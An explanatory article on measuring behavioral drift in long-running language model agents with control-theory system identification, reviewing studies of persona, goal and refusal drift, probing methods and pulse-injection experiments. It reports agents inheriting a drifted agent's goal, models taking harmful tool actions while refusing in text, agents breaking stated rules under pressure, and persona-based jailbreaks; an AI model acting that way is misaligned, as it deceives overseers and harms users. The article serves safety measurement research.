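# Measuring behavioral drift in long-running language model agents with system identification

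## What is behavioral drift, and what does system identification add?

Behavioral drift is a change in how a language model agent behaves over one long interaction while the model itself stays the same. An agent is a language model that works through many steps, often with tools such as a file editor, inside software that feeds it text and carries out its commands. Over a long run, the agent may lose the character its developer gave it, stray from its goal, or become more or less likely to refuse requests. System identification is the branch of control engineering that works out how a system responds over time. Engineers feed the system chosen inputs, record its outputs, and fit a mathematical model to the two. Researchers have recently begun to apply parts of this method to language models, but how much such measurements can reveal about drift is an open question.

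In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured drift in a real programming session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that ran for 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps. At twelve points, they copied the session's state, asked the copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy. When asked for its favorite programming language, the model said it had no preference after meaningless filler text of the same length, but picked Python after the real session. A second language model graded every answer from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully in the manner of the usual assistant). Answers that followed the real session scored 0.72 points lower on average than those that followed the filler.

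The effect is common, but its size is hard to measure. When Ding and colleagues gave the same session to 23 models from ten organizations, 17 of them shifted by at least 0.30 points. A Claude model had written that session, so for most of the 23 the test measures how another model's transcript changes a model's behavior, which may differ from the effect of its own work. The result also depends on the grader. Across a larger set of 57 sessions, the average shift was up according to some of the five grading models and down according to others. Newer models vary widely, with Claude Opus 5 shifting by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

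The Python answer is an example of persona drift, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines as a progressive divergence from the model's assigned role. This drift can be narrow. In the sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, the models kept describing themselves as AI assistants while their tone and their willingness to voice preferences changed.

Goal drift is a change in what the agent is trying to do. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents ran a simulated hedge fund and were told to maximize profit. Recent models mostly kept to that goal when the researchers directly pushed them away from it. But when the researchers started them from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its behavior and did not return to the original goal.

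The evidence is much weaker for drift in refusal, a change in which requests the agent refuses as the session goes on. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure for tracking refusals through a long dialogue. The investigator first discusses a fictional "Model-Z" and later has the model treat Model-Z as itself. A shift in refusals could therefore come from the length of the conversation, from the fiction, or from the point where the model begins to treat Model-Z as itself.

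### How a fixed model can change its behavior

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it generates text from its input, and these do not change while the agent runs. Everything the agent carries from one reply to the next is in its context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces a reply. The context usually opens with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the developer that the user typically does not see. It then grows with each turn, which is one exchange of input and reply. If a user types "Morning, and a window seat", the agent can answer sensibly only because the context already contains a request for a flight to Boston.

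Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, from whom the flight example comes, write this down as a dynamical system. With the letters slightly changed, it reads:

r(n) = Φ(c(n))

c(n+1) = ψ(c(n), r(n), u(n))

y(n) = Γ(r(n))

Here c(n) is the context at turn n, and Φ is the model with frozen weights, which turns the context into a reply r(n). The rule ψ combines the old context, the reply and any outside input u(n) into the next context. Γ is a measurement that reduces the reply to a quantity the experimenter cares about, y(n), such as a persona score. Because the context changes at every turn, the same question can get a different answer at turn 900 than at turn 1, even though Φ stays fixed.

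Whoever builds the agent controls part of ψ, namely the context-update rule, by which the surrounding software keeps, drops, summarizes or overwrites text between turns. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) compares a rule that appends each new output to a growing transcript with one that keeps only the latest output. A common compromise is to truncate the transcript to a fixed length; in Kaplanski's main experiments, the model saw only the last 12,000 characters. Two agents with identical weights but different update rules are different dynamical systems, so we shouldn't expect them to drift alike.

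A context can run to hundreds of thousands of words, so writing out ψ and Φ in full is infeasible. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that control engineers never fully characterized the jet engine either, but found a few quantities they could sense and correct while it ran. Similarly, system identification estimates how one measured output responds to one chosen input, without describing most of the state.

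### The identification loop

System identification has four steps, which are often repeated. The experimenter applies a chosen input, records the output, fits a model that relates the two, and tests the model on data not used in the fit. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, emphasizes the last step because many models can explain the data they were fitted to, but they differ in how well they generalize to new inputs.

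A small example will serve for the rest of the section. Let y(t) be how far an agent's persona score has moved from its starting level at turn t, and let u(t) be the strength of some disturbance in that turn, say a message that presses the agent to talk about its feelings. Suppose the two obey

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t), with a = 0.8 and b = 1.

At each turn, 80% of the previous turn's displacement remains, and the new disturbance adds its effect. The numbers are invented, but this is the simplest case of the model that Sivaranjani and colleagues write as x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k), where x may be a list of numbers and A and B are matrices.

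An experimenter who did not know a and b could estimate them by regressing each turn's score on the previous turn's score and disturbance. This works only if the input varies enough to distinguish between candidate values of a and b, a requirement engineers call persistent excitation. Suppose the experimenter applies a disturbance of 1 at every turn and starts recording only after the score has settled at 5. Then a = 0.8 with b = 1 fits the record perfectly, but so do a = 0.5 with b = 2.5 and a = 0 with b = 5. The last pair describes an agent with no memory. A recording of an ordinary session may not meet this requirement, because nobody chose the inputs to meet it.

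### Linearity, time invariance and three kinds of response

The example is a linear time-invariant (LTI) system. Linearity requires additivity, meaning that the response to two disturbances together is the sum of the responses to each alone, and scaling, meaning that a disturbance twice as strong produces a response twice as large. Time invariance means that the same disturbance produces the same response whether it arrives at turn 5 or turn 500. Real agents break these conditions. For example, a score on a scale from 0 to 3 cannot move by five points, however strong the disturbance.

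These assumptions make it possible to predict the score from very little data. If y(0) = 0 and the only disturbance is one of size 1 at turn 0, the score moves by 1 at turn 1. The displacement is then multiplied by 0.8 each turn, giving 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and so on. This curve is the impulse response, the course of the output after one brief input. Its half-life, the time in which the displacement halves, is ln 2 / −ln 0.8, or about 3.1 turns.

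Because responses add, the model can then predict the response to any other pattern of disturbances. If one pulse occurs at turn 5 and another at turn 9, then by turn 10 the first has faded to 0.41 and the second contributes 1, so the model predicts 1.41. Comparing this prediction with the measured value tests additivity, since the value would be lower if the agent grew used to such messages and higher if the first message had primed it.

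If the disturbance is switched on and held at 1, the score moves through 1, 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95 and levels off at b/(1 − a) = 5, five times the input. This is the step response, and it covers half the distance to its final level in the same 3.1 turns. Measurements spaced too far apart can miss this rise. The twelve measuring points of Ding and colleagues are about a hundred turns apart on average. An agent with a half-life of three turns would have settled long before the second point, so the record would show a flat line at the new level but not how quickly the agent reached it. Their main results do look flat, with the shift present early and not growing as the session continues. To see the onset, they had to sample the start of the session much more densely. There, some models shifted almost at once, others shifted after tens of steps, and one barely shifted.

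A third way to test the system is to vary the input as a sine wave. The output of an LTI system eventually settles into a sine wave of the same period, with a different height and a shift in time. The ratio of the output's height to the input's is the gain, and the shift is the phase. The gain and phase at every frequency make up the frequency response. The example has the following gain and phase.

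| Period of the input | Gain | Delay of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 20 turns | 2.91 | 3.6 turns |
| 8 turns | 1.40 | 2.2 turns |
| 4 turns | 0.78 | 1.4 turns |
| 2 turns | 0.56 | 1.0 turn |

This imaginary agent responds to slow pressure, while the effects of fast alternation largely cancel out. It would yield to an hour of steady coaxing but change little in response to a user whose mood flips with every message. Engineers call such a system low-pass. The definitions can be extended to nonlinear systems. *Frequency Response of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) defines gain through the energy of the output and the input over one period, which reduces to the usual ratio when the system is linear.

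For an LTI system that starts from rest, any one of the three responses determines the other two. An experimenter might still measure more than one to check whether the agent is LTI. If the step response predicted from the pulse data differs from the measured one, the agent is not an LTI system over that range.

### What the poles reveal

The pole in the example is a = 0.8. A pole is a number in a fitted linear model that sets how fast a response decays and whether it oscillates. If a is 0.99, the half-life rises to about 69 turns. If a is exactly 1, the displacement from each disturbance is permanent. If a is above 1, the displacement grows without any further disturbance, which a bounded score can't do for long.

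A negative pole makes the response switch sides. With a = −0.8, one pulse gives 1, −0.8, 0.64, −0.51, as if the agent overcorrected at every turn, too formal after having been too familiar. Slower swings need a model that looks back two turns, and a pair of complex poles. The rule

y(t+1) = 1.13·y(t) − 0.64·y(t−1) + u(t)

has poles of size 0.8 at an angle of 45 degrees. After a single pulse the score rises to about 1.13, falls back to zero at turn 4, overshoots to −0.46 at turn 6 and returns to zero at turn 8. The size of the poles sets the decay, again a factor of 0.8 per turn, and their angle sets the length of the cycle, eight turns. An agent like this would seem to have recovered at turn 4, and a researcher who stopped there would miss the rebound.

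### Paired controls and the stochastic floor

An actual agent's behavior is less clean than these curves. The agent may drift without a disturbance, and it picks its words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point diverge even without one.

A paired control, which is a run that matches the disturbed run in everything except the disturbance, deals with the first. If the agent in the example also drifts by a constant amount d each turn, so that y(t+1) = 0.8·y(t) + u(t) + d, subtracting the control run from the disturbed run cancels d and leaves only the response to the disturbance. This works only as well as the two runs match, and what the difference measures depends on the control. The filler text in *ContextEcho* had the same length and turn structure as the real session but no content, so the 0.72-point gap measures the effect of real work compared with gibberish. It does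 not isolate the effect of that particular session, and Ding and colleagues got shifts of similar size when they substituted a shuffled session or an unrelated one.

Randomness is harder to remove. The stochastic floor is how much two undisturbed runs differ through random sampling alone. Kaplanski fed the model gpt-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps, inserted a piece of foreign text into some of the runs, and sorted the final texts into clusters. With enough inserted text, about 67% of the disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their controls, but two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. The largest effect above the floor was about 32 percentage points.

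If each turn in the example also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two long undisturbed runs has a standard deviation of about 1.18. That is larger than the peak of the response to a pulse of size 1, so an experimenter would learn almost nothing from one pair of runs. Averaging over a hundred pairs reduces the standard error to about 0.12, and the response stays above twice that error for roughly seven turns. Detecting a fast-decaying response therefore takes fewer runs than following it to the end.

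### From reachable outputs to measured dynamics

In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues used control theory to study which outputs a prompt can make a language model produce, rather than how its behavior drifts. They knew of only one earlier study of the subject, by Soatto and colleagues, which was limited to "meaningful sentences". They define the state as the sequence of tokens so far (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step either the user or the model adds a token. An output is reachable if some input leads to it. With prompts of at most ten tokens placed before a passage from Wikipedia, they could make the model produce the passage's true next token at least 97% of the time. Some tokens that the model had rated among the least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

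This shows that short inputs can have very large immediate effects, but not how long those effects last, because Bhargava and colleagues looked at the output straight after the prompt. They also noted that a language model's state grows with every token, whereas an ordinary LTI model has a state of fixed size, so language models fit the classical theory poorly in this respect.

*GenCtrl* (2026) later extended the question of reachability to dialogue. It treats a conversation as a control process, estimates which outputs a user can reach from any starting point, and found current models "seldom controllable on simple tasks". In one test, which Amo Alonso and Pavone reproduce, the user tried to set the formality of text from a small model, Gemma3-4B. After five turns of feedback, the user could dependably reach barely half the formality scale. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati,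 Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider exchange between the two fields, covering language models as assistants to control engineers, control methods for steering language models, and language models as dynamical systems. Nosrati and colleagues observe that models build up state across turns, which makes their behavior sequential and state-dependent, and that standard benchmarks of isolated questions do not measure this.

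Ten searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that runs the full loop of designing an input, recording the output, fitting a dynamic model and testing it on new data for an agent's persona, goals or refusals. The searches did not cover the wider web or the news, so unpublished work inside companies, or a paper under an unexpected title, could well exist. They did find studies that each complete part of the loop.

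The closest work is *Drift No More?* (2025), which fits the change in a drift score D from one turn to the next as a + b·D plus noise. In the terms of the example, this is a first-order model with its pole at 1 + b. The fitted b was consistently negative, which means the score tends to return toward some level, and the fit explained between 28% and 72% of the variance. But the regression has no input term, so it can describe how drift evolves under the conditions of the experiment and can't predict what one more disturbance would do.

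Studies of opinion in groups of language models go further in fitting and testing models of behavior. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had agents argue over contested topics, fitted several models of how opinions spread, most of them linear, and tested them on held-out runs. Adding a pull toward a fixed opinion, specific to the language model and the topic, cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) similarly fits a linear model to rounds 0 to 7 of a discussion and runs it forward to predict rounds 8 to 10. Both results give some support to the idea that simple linear rules can track what language models do over time. But an opinion on a contested topic is quite different from a persona or a goal, and Probine and colleagues varied the agents' starting opinions without applying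 any designed input during the discussion.

Other studies have used designed inputs. Kaplanski injects texts as pulses of known size, with proper controls, but the output is the cluster in which a text ends up, and the fitted curve relates effect to dose without modeling change over time. *MathBode* (2025) applies sinusoidal inputs and reports gain and phase for answers to mathematics problems. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) is closer to the topic of refusal because it fits linear dynamics to sort replies by safety. However, its time step is one token, so it describes how a reply develops and doesn't measure whether the agent refuses more at turn 200 than at turn 2.

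An appendix to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a further experiment, not yet run, that would disturb the software around a GPT-5.4 coding agent and compare 50 disturbed runs with 50 clean ones on each of 50 programming tasks. It would measure the agent's sensitivity by how often its final output changes, but would not track how its behavior changes over time.

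## What can be measured in a running agent without disturbing it?

System identification needs a number at every turn, but an agent produces text and tool calls. The measurement Γ in the equations above converts this output into numbers. The choice of Γ matters because the same session can show clear drift on one measure and none on another.

### Turning replies into numbers

The usual method is to ask the agent a fixed test question, called a probe, and have another language model, called the judge, grade the answer. *ContextEcho* has 25 probes, such as "Are you a person?" and "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?". A judge can detect a change of tone that a keyword search would miss, but judges sometimes disagree. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 graded the same 190 answers, they gave the same score on 61% and were within one point on 94%. Subtracting a control run's scores corrects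 for a judge that is consistently strict or lenient, but not for disagreement over which answers count as in character. That disagreement is probably why five judges' estimates of the average shift across the 57 sessions ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 points.

A grade from 0 to 3 is also only a ranking. The step from 0 to 1 may be a larger change in behavior than the step from 2 to 3, so an agent with linear dynamics could look nonlinear on this scale.

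Estimating a refusal rate takes many answers. If an agent refuses half the time, 100 answers give a standard error of five percentage points, and the experimenter needs another 100 at the next turn. The rate also doesn't measure how firm the refusals are, since an agent close to complying and one far from it can both refuse 100% of the time.

What an agent does with its tools may not match its written refusal. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that use tools, includes 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, according to the judge, the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in the text. For Llama-4-Scout, the share was about half of 272 cases. A researcher who read only the text could count all of these mismatched cases as safe.

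Text embeddings need no judge. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the angle between two lists serves as a distance. One can then plot how far each reply lies from the first. This is cheap, but the distance mixes changes of persona with changes of topic, and a sentence can lie very close to its own negation. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, adds that embedding similarity can't distinguish a uniform fading of an agent's character from an uneven change in its traits. Tanner instead samples many answers to each probe and measures the distance between their distributions, which costs far more samples. (Another option is the divergence from a reference model's word probabilities.)

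### The Assistant Axis

The measures so far use only the agent's output. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured persona from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it generates text. They used three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They first had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Every role had five system prompts and the same 240 questions, which makes 1,200 answers per role. A judge discarded answers in which the role did not come through. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations in a middle layer over the remaining answers, and did the same for the model in its default character. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

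v = (average for the default assistant) − (average over the fully played roles)

If h(n) is the average activation over the reply at turn n, the persona score is its projection onto that direction:

y(n) = h(n)·v / |v|

A high score means that the reply resembles the usual assistant internally, whatever its topic.

Other language models played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The score stayed close to the assistant's normal range in coding and writing. It fell much further when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI.

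They converted each user message into an embedding and used it to predict the next reply's position on the axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. This looks like a system with little memory, where *a* from the earlier example is near zero. But the simulated user was responding to the model, so each message also carries information about the conversation before it, and the regression can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of that history.

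The score only partly tracks harmful behavior. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen, Llama and Gemma a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues found stronger evidence that the axis has some causal role. When they kept activations from falling below a floor along the axis, harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

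Ding and colleagues got a different result when they pushed Qwen 3 32B back along the same axis after a coding session. The projection recovered, but the judge's persona score fell slightly, by 0.24 points. They intervened at a single layer, whereas Lu and colleagues found they needed to intervene at several layers at once, so the two results may not conflict. Still, anyone who uses the projection as a proxy for visible behavior needs to check that the two change together in their setting.

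The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to Claude or GPT models through the ordinary interface. Lu and colleagues tested no frontier model, and they think the assumption that the assistant persona corresponds to a single linear direction is probably flawed.

### Why a probe should go to a copy

A probe left in the conversation becomes an input, because the agent rereads the question and its answer at every later turn. Suppose each probe lowers the example agent's score by 0.2. With a = 0.8, probing at every turn would eventually lower the score by 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1 point, and the experimenter would mistake the effect of the measurement for drift.

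Nudges of this size are realistic. In ten of their sessions, Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange unrelated to persona, such as a request for bare unit conversions with one worked example. Three versions of this exchange raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to between 1.90 and 2.16. An exchange reminding the model that it was an AI without preferences raised it to 2.91. A probe such as "Are you a person?" could well act as a weak version of that reminder.

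Their method of probing a copy and then discarding it, which they call snapshot-then-probe, avoids the problem. Before each probe they add a sentence that asks the model to set the coding task aside, and they define the drift gap at step t as

Δ(t) = average over probes of (score after filler − score after the real session)

A positive gap means that the real session moved the model away from its usual character. Copying also lets the experimenter draw many answers from the same context and average out the sampling noise. With five answers per condition, the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was +0.80 under the Sonnet judge and −0.20 under the GPT-5 judge. With 125 answers, the gaps were +0.90 and +0.82.

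The 57 sessions, mostly software work, came from 29 donors. Of these sessions, 32 were recorded in Claude Code and 25 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The comparison of 23 models used only the five probes about the model as a programmer. Among the 22 models measured at all twelve points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B, which became slightly more assistant-like, to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B.

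The shift depended heavily on the type of question. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.09 for questions about name and identity, but 0.61 for the programmer questions and 0.63 for questions about the model's relationship with the user. On arithmetic and general knowledge, 21 of 22 models showed no gap, so the real session did not simply make answers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had a gap of 1.18 at a late point when Ding and colleagues removed the framing sentence from both conditions, so that sentence doesn't explain the effect.

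The closest thing to a step response in this work is a denser set of measurements at the start of the session:

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

For the three models that drift, most of the 95% intervals extend about 0.4 points either way. Sonnet 4.6 shifted somewhere between steps 5 and 25, but the data can't show whether it did so gradually or in one jump, so they don't determine a pole.

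In a rerun with untruncated contexts, the gap changed by only 0.01 from beginning to end, with an interval from −0.17 to +0.18. The rerun tested a limitation of the main runs, where the copies held a window of roughly 30,000 characters. A copy from late in the session therefore carried no more text than one from the middle, which alone could flatten the later part of the curve. When the software compacted the context, replacing old text with a summary, the gap fell by 0.03 on average across 169 compactions, too little to distinguish from zero.

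### What the copy contains

An agent's context and memory files are text, so whoever runs the agent can usually copy them without disturbing it. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) made part of the state unusually easy to read. Each of its 25 simulated agents had a fixed original profile and an editable current one, which listed the agent's values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The simulation saved the current profile at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent had just revised it. If it had recorded only the revisions, the agents' behavior would have determined the sampling times.

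A saved profile shows what the agent wrote about itself. Ng and colleagues warn that self-description, behavior and underlying preferences need not coincide.

Other parts of the state are harder to capture. An agent's next step can depend on files, running programs or a website, and a copied transcript restores none of these. Companies often withhold the model's activations and its full reasoning. They can also change a model's weights without announcing it, and the experiment then no longer measures behavioral drift as defined here. Ding and colleagues recorded collection dates and model names for this reason.

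A persona probe may produce an opinion that wasn't in the agent's state before the probe. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested for a similar effect with a game in which a model secretly picked one of ten numbers and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which number it had picked. GPT-4o changed its answer in 43% of turns, and did so at least once in every game, even at temperature zero. The answers were stable only when the context contained the chosen number. Otherwise, each copy apparently had to choose a number again based on the conversation so far.

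### When statements and actions come apart

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured both outputs. They asked models for their position on a moral, safety or political question, then asked again after debate, attempts at persuasion, reading or research. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool or action implied a position. The table shows how often each measure changed.

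| Model and activity | Stated position | Action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Neither stated positions nor actions are consistently the more sensitive measure. Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, the stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation continued. An experimenter who measured only statements would conclude too soon that the response had settled.

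AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng's later account of the study, goes further, stating that an agent "can deny any change in its stated position" while acting differently. The percentages only partly support this. They are averages over many questions, so they don't show how often the same agent does both. They also count every changed answer, including those that random sampling alone would have changed. If tool choices are noisier than stated positions, some of the difference between 1.7% and 9.9% is noise. Repeating the study with neutral text in place of the research would show how much.

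Verbal measures can also fail when scores are already near the top of the scale. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every agent expressed strong commitment to its rules, scoring at least 4 out of 5, yet agents broke those rules under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. That study covers agents whose underlying model is replaced, which is not drift in the sense used here, but the same ceiling effect would hide drift in a long session.

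Accurate information inside the model doesn't guarantee matching behavior either. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, find its way through a grid with walls and a locked door. They could tell from its activations, with at least 89% accuracy, whether the model held the key. But editing the activations they tested gave little control over its next move. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and chose that direction anyway. The study used one model in a toy world, but it's a good reason to record actions directly, even when activations are available.

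A copy of the agent can carry out a small task without disturbing the live agent. Ding and colleagues asked copies for a single shell command with no introduction. For the main session, Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies were typically about seven times as long after the real context as after filler. Reply length can be measured in characters without a judge, and the difference shows that the shift extends beyond answers about favorite languages.

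### Putting the input on a scale

The experimenter must also quantify the input, for example by counting the tokens added to the context or the rounds of argument, or by ranking messages from a mild request to a threat. Doubling any of these numbers does not necessarily double the effect.

Tanner's own experiment is a warning about tokens. Tanner filled an agent's context with the same bureaucratic text in a loop and found that the distances between its answers to different probes shrank by up to about 5%. With varied text there was no measurable change through 150,000 tokens, so the repetition had caused the effect and the length had not. (Those distances start at their maximum, so a shift that kept the answers to different probes fully distinct wouldn't register.)

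Geng and colleagues had models read texts of 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens. Longer conservative texts generally had more effect. With progressive texts, a shift usually came early or not at all, so the last 60,000 tokens might add little. The models already leaned progressive, so they had less room to move in that direction. The effect of short texts can also saturate. When Ding and colleagues tried persona reminders of about 30, 75 and 200 tokens, the shortest was enough to bring three of four Claude models to the top of the scale.

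More pressure can produce less measured drift. Ng and colleagues made water scarcer by deducting 1, 2 or 3 units from each agent per time step. In the runs they compare in detail, nine of 25 agents changed their moral boundaries at the lowest rate, and four of 25 did at each of the higher rates. Agents could revise their profile only after collecting enough important memories. Many died first, so the stronger pressure removed the agents whose response the experiment was meant to record.

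A linear model of the dynamics can still work when the response isn't proportional to the size of the input. Suppose an input of size u produces a response of g(u)·0.8^k after k further turns, where g flattens out as u grows. If doubling u raises the response by 50% at every delay, the decay rate hasn't changed, and the experimenter can use g(u) instead of u as the model's input. If the response to a larger input also fades more slowly, this substitution won't work, because the dynamics depend on the input's size. Telling these cases apart requires measuring several input sizes at several delays, since a single before-and-after comparison for each size doesn't show how fast the response fades.

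For ordinary messages, content probably matters more than length. One possible scale, based on the regression by Lu and colleagues, is the position on the axis predicted from a message's embedding. The experimenter would have to fit this predictor on separate conversations, because otherwise the input scale would already contain the output it is supposed to explain.

### Turns or tokens

Whether a system looks time-invariant can depend on the unit used to measure time. Suppose an instruction's influence halves with every 2,000 tokens of later text. If turns are 200 tokens long, its half-life is ten turns. If the agent then starts reading large files and turns grow to 4,000 tokens, the half-life drops to half a turn. The agent's dynamics seem to have changed when measured in turns, even though the decay rate per token is the same.

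The number of replies may instead matter more than their length if each reply influences the next because the model imitates its own recent style. In an agent, one turn can also contain many steps. The main session in *ContextEcho* averaged about eight steps per turn, so the 3.1-turn half-life in the earlier example would correspond to roughly 24 steps.

Experiments that lengthen a conversation usually increase turns and tokens together. To separate their effects, one can vary the length of each turn while keeping the number of turns fixed, then vary the number of turns while keeping the total length fixed. If the decay curves line up better when plotted against tokens than against turns, tokens are the better measure of elapsed time; if they line up better against turns, turns are.

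Without such a comparison, it's easy to overstate how long an effect lasts. Ding and colleagues inserted up to 20 turns between a persona reminder and the probe and found no decay in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the inserted turns were exchanges like "run the tests" and "done", so 20 of them add very little text. A later test on Claude Sonnet 5 is more convincing because it used real session messages, and the reminder's effect lasted through more than 50 of them.

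Some changes don't track the number of turns or tokens. In *MICROVERSE*, an agent could revise its profile only when the importance scores of its new memories reached a threshold. Within 40 time steps, five of 25 agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, and one did at a threshold of 150. For an agent with this kind of memory, the record needs to include the time of every memory update as well as the turns and tokens.

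## What happens after one brief disturbance?

To estimate an impulse response, an experimenter copies the conversation at some turn and continues both copies. One branch receives a single extra message, and the control branch receives nothing or neutral text of the same length. From then on, the experimenter treats both branches alike and measures the output of each at every later turn. Repeating this with many pairs gives

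Δ(k) = average over pairs of (output in the disturbed branch − output in the control branch), k turns after the injection.

If the agent is an LTI system, Δ(k) is the impulse response multiplied by the size of the disturbance.

After the disturbance, both branches can receive the same scripted user messages or interact with the same simulated user. With a script, any lasting difference comes from the agent and its context. A simulated user reacts to what the agent writes, so the branches soon receive different messages, and Δ(k) describes the agent and the user together. This design is closer to real use, but it doesn't reveal whether the agent or the user is sustaining the effect.

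The size of the response varies between measures, so it helps to divide by the first value. The retention ratio is

R(k) = Δ(k) / Δ(1),

and its values over successive turns make up the recovery profile. For the agent with a = 0.8, the profile is the same as the impulse response, which already starts at 1. If a profile levels off above zero, the difference that remains is a persistent offset, c. The simplest model with an offset is Δ(k) = c + (Δ(1) − c)·a^(k−1), which has one pole at a for the part that fades and another at exactly 1 for the part that stays.

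The ratio is unreliable when its denominator, the first difference Δ(1), is small relative to its standard error. If Δ(1) is 0.3 and each average has a standard error of 0.12, the ratio is uncertain by at least 0.4. If the effect starts late, Δ(1) is close to zero and the experimenter has to divide by the peak difference instead.

An average can also hide what individual runs do. Suppose each displaced run has a 20% chance per turn of jumping all the way back. The average displacement is then multiplied by 0.8 each turn, exactly as in the example, even though no single run recovers gradually. Only the individual runs can show whether recovery is gradual or sudden.

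### How much text moves a loop

Kaplanski ran the most systematic pulse experiments of this kind. In the main version of the gpt-4o-mini loops described earlier, the software appends each output, up to 120 tokens long, to the transcript. At one of the 30 steps, it injects 5 to 400 tokens of foreign text (up to 3,000 in later experiments). Kaplanski then embeds the last 4,000 characters of the transcript, roughly six or seven steps, and clusters the embeddings.

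The most effective text came from a late step of another run of the same loop. Kaplanski calls it adversarial, although it is a plausible continuation and contains no instruction or attack. The neutral text consisted of off-topic, encyclopedia-style paragraphs.

Because the output is a cluster, there is no difference Δ(k) to average. Kaplanski instead counts runs, using three endpoints:

- Raw switching is the share of disturbed runs that end in a different cluster from their paired controls.
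- Net switching is raw switching minus the stochastic floor of about 35%.
- Persistent escape is the share of runs that changed cluster at the injection and were still displaced at the end. A loose version counts runs that end anywhere outside their original cluster, and a strict version counts only those that end in the cluster they entered at the injection.

(The formal definition of raw switching compares a run's final cluster with its own cluster before the injection, instead of with a control. The 35% floor fits the version with paired controls, so the subtraction makes sense only for that one.)

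Raw switching reaches 50% at a dose of about 40 tokens, or two sentences. Three ways of fitting the curve gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens. Because 50% is only 15 points above the floor and raw switching levels off near 67%, this small dose makes the system sound more fragile than it is. Neutral text had no visible effect in this loop; raw switching stayed between 22% and 26% at every dose.

The result was different in a loop built as a dialog between two roles, where five tokens of neutral text gave 62% raw switching and larger doses added little. That figure includes any switching that would have happened without the added text, so it may reflect the dialog's instability more than the effect of the five tokens.

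Whether a run stayed displaced after the disturbance depended on how much of the transcript the software kept. Kaplanski compared the usual loop, which keeps the last 12,000 characters, with one that keeps the whole transcript.

| Outcome at the last step | Bounded history, 400 tokens | Full history, 400 tokens | Full history, 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the original cluster | 36% | about 50% | 75–80% |
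| Still in the cluster entered at injection | 16% | under 50% | 51% |

In the bounded loop, the injected text drops out of the context within 10 to 15 steps. After that, it can affect the run only through the outputs it has already influenced, which remain in the transcript longer. With full history, the model can still read the injected text at the last step. The strict rate stayed close to 16% as the injected text grew from 5 to 400 tokens, which fits this explanation, since the software deletes the text whatever its length. When Kaplanski judged only the final output instead of the last 4,000 characters, the rate at 400 tokens rose to 27%.

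Neither version of persistent escape subtracts a floor. Some runs that changed cluster at the injection would have left their original cluster later even without it, so 36% overstates the lasting effect by an unknown amount.

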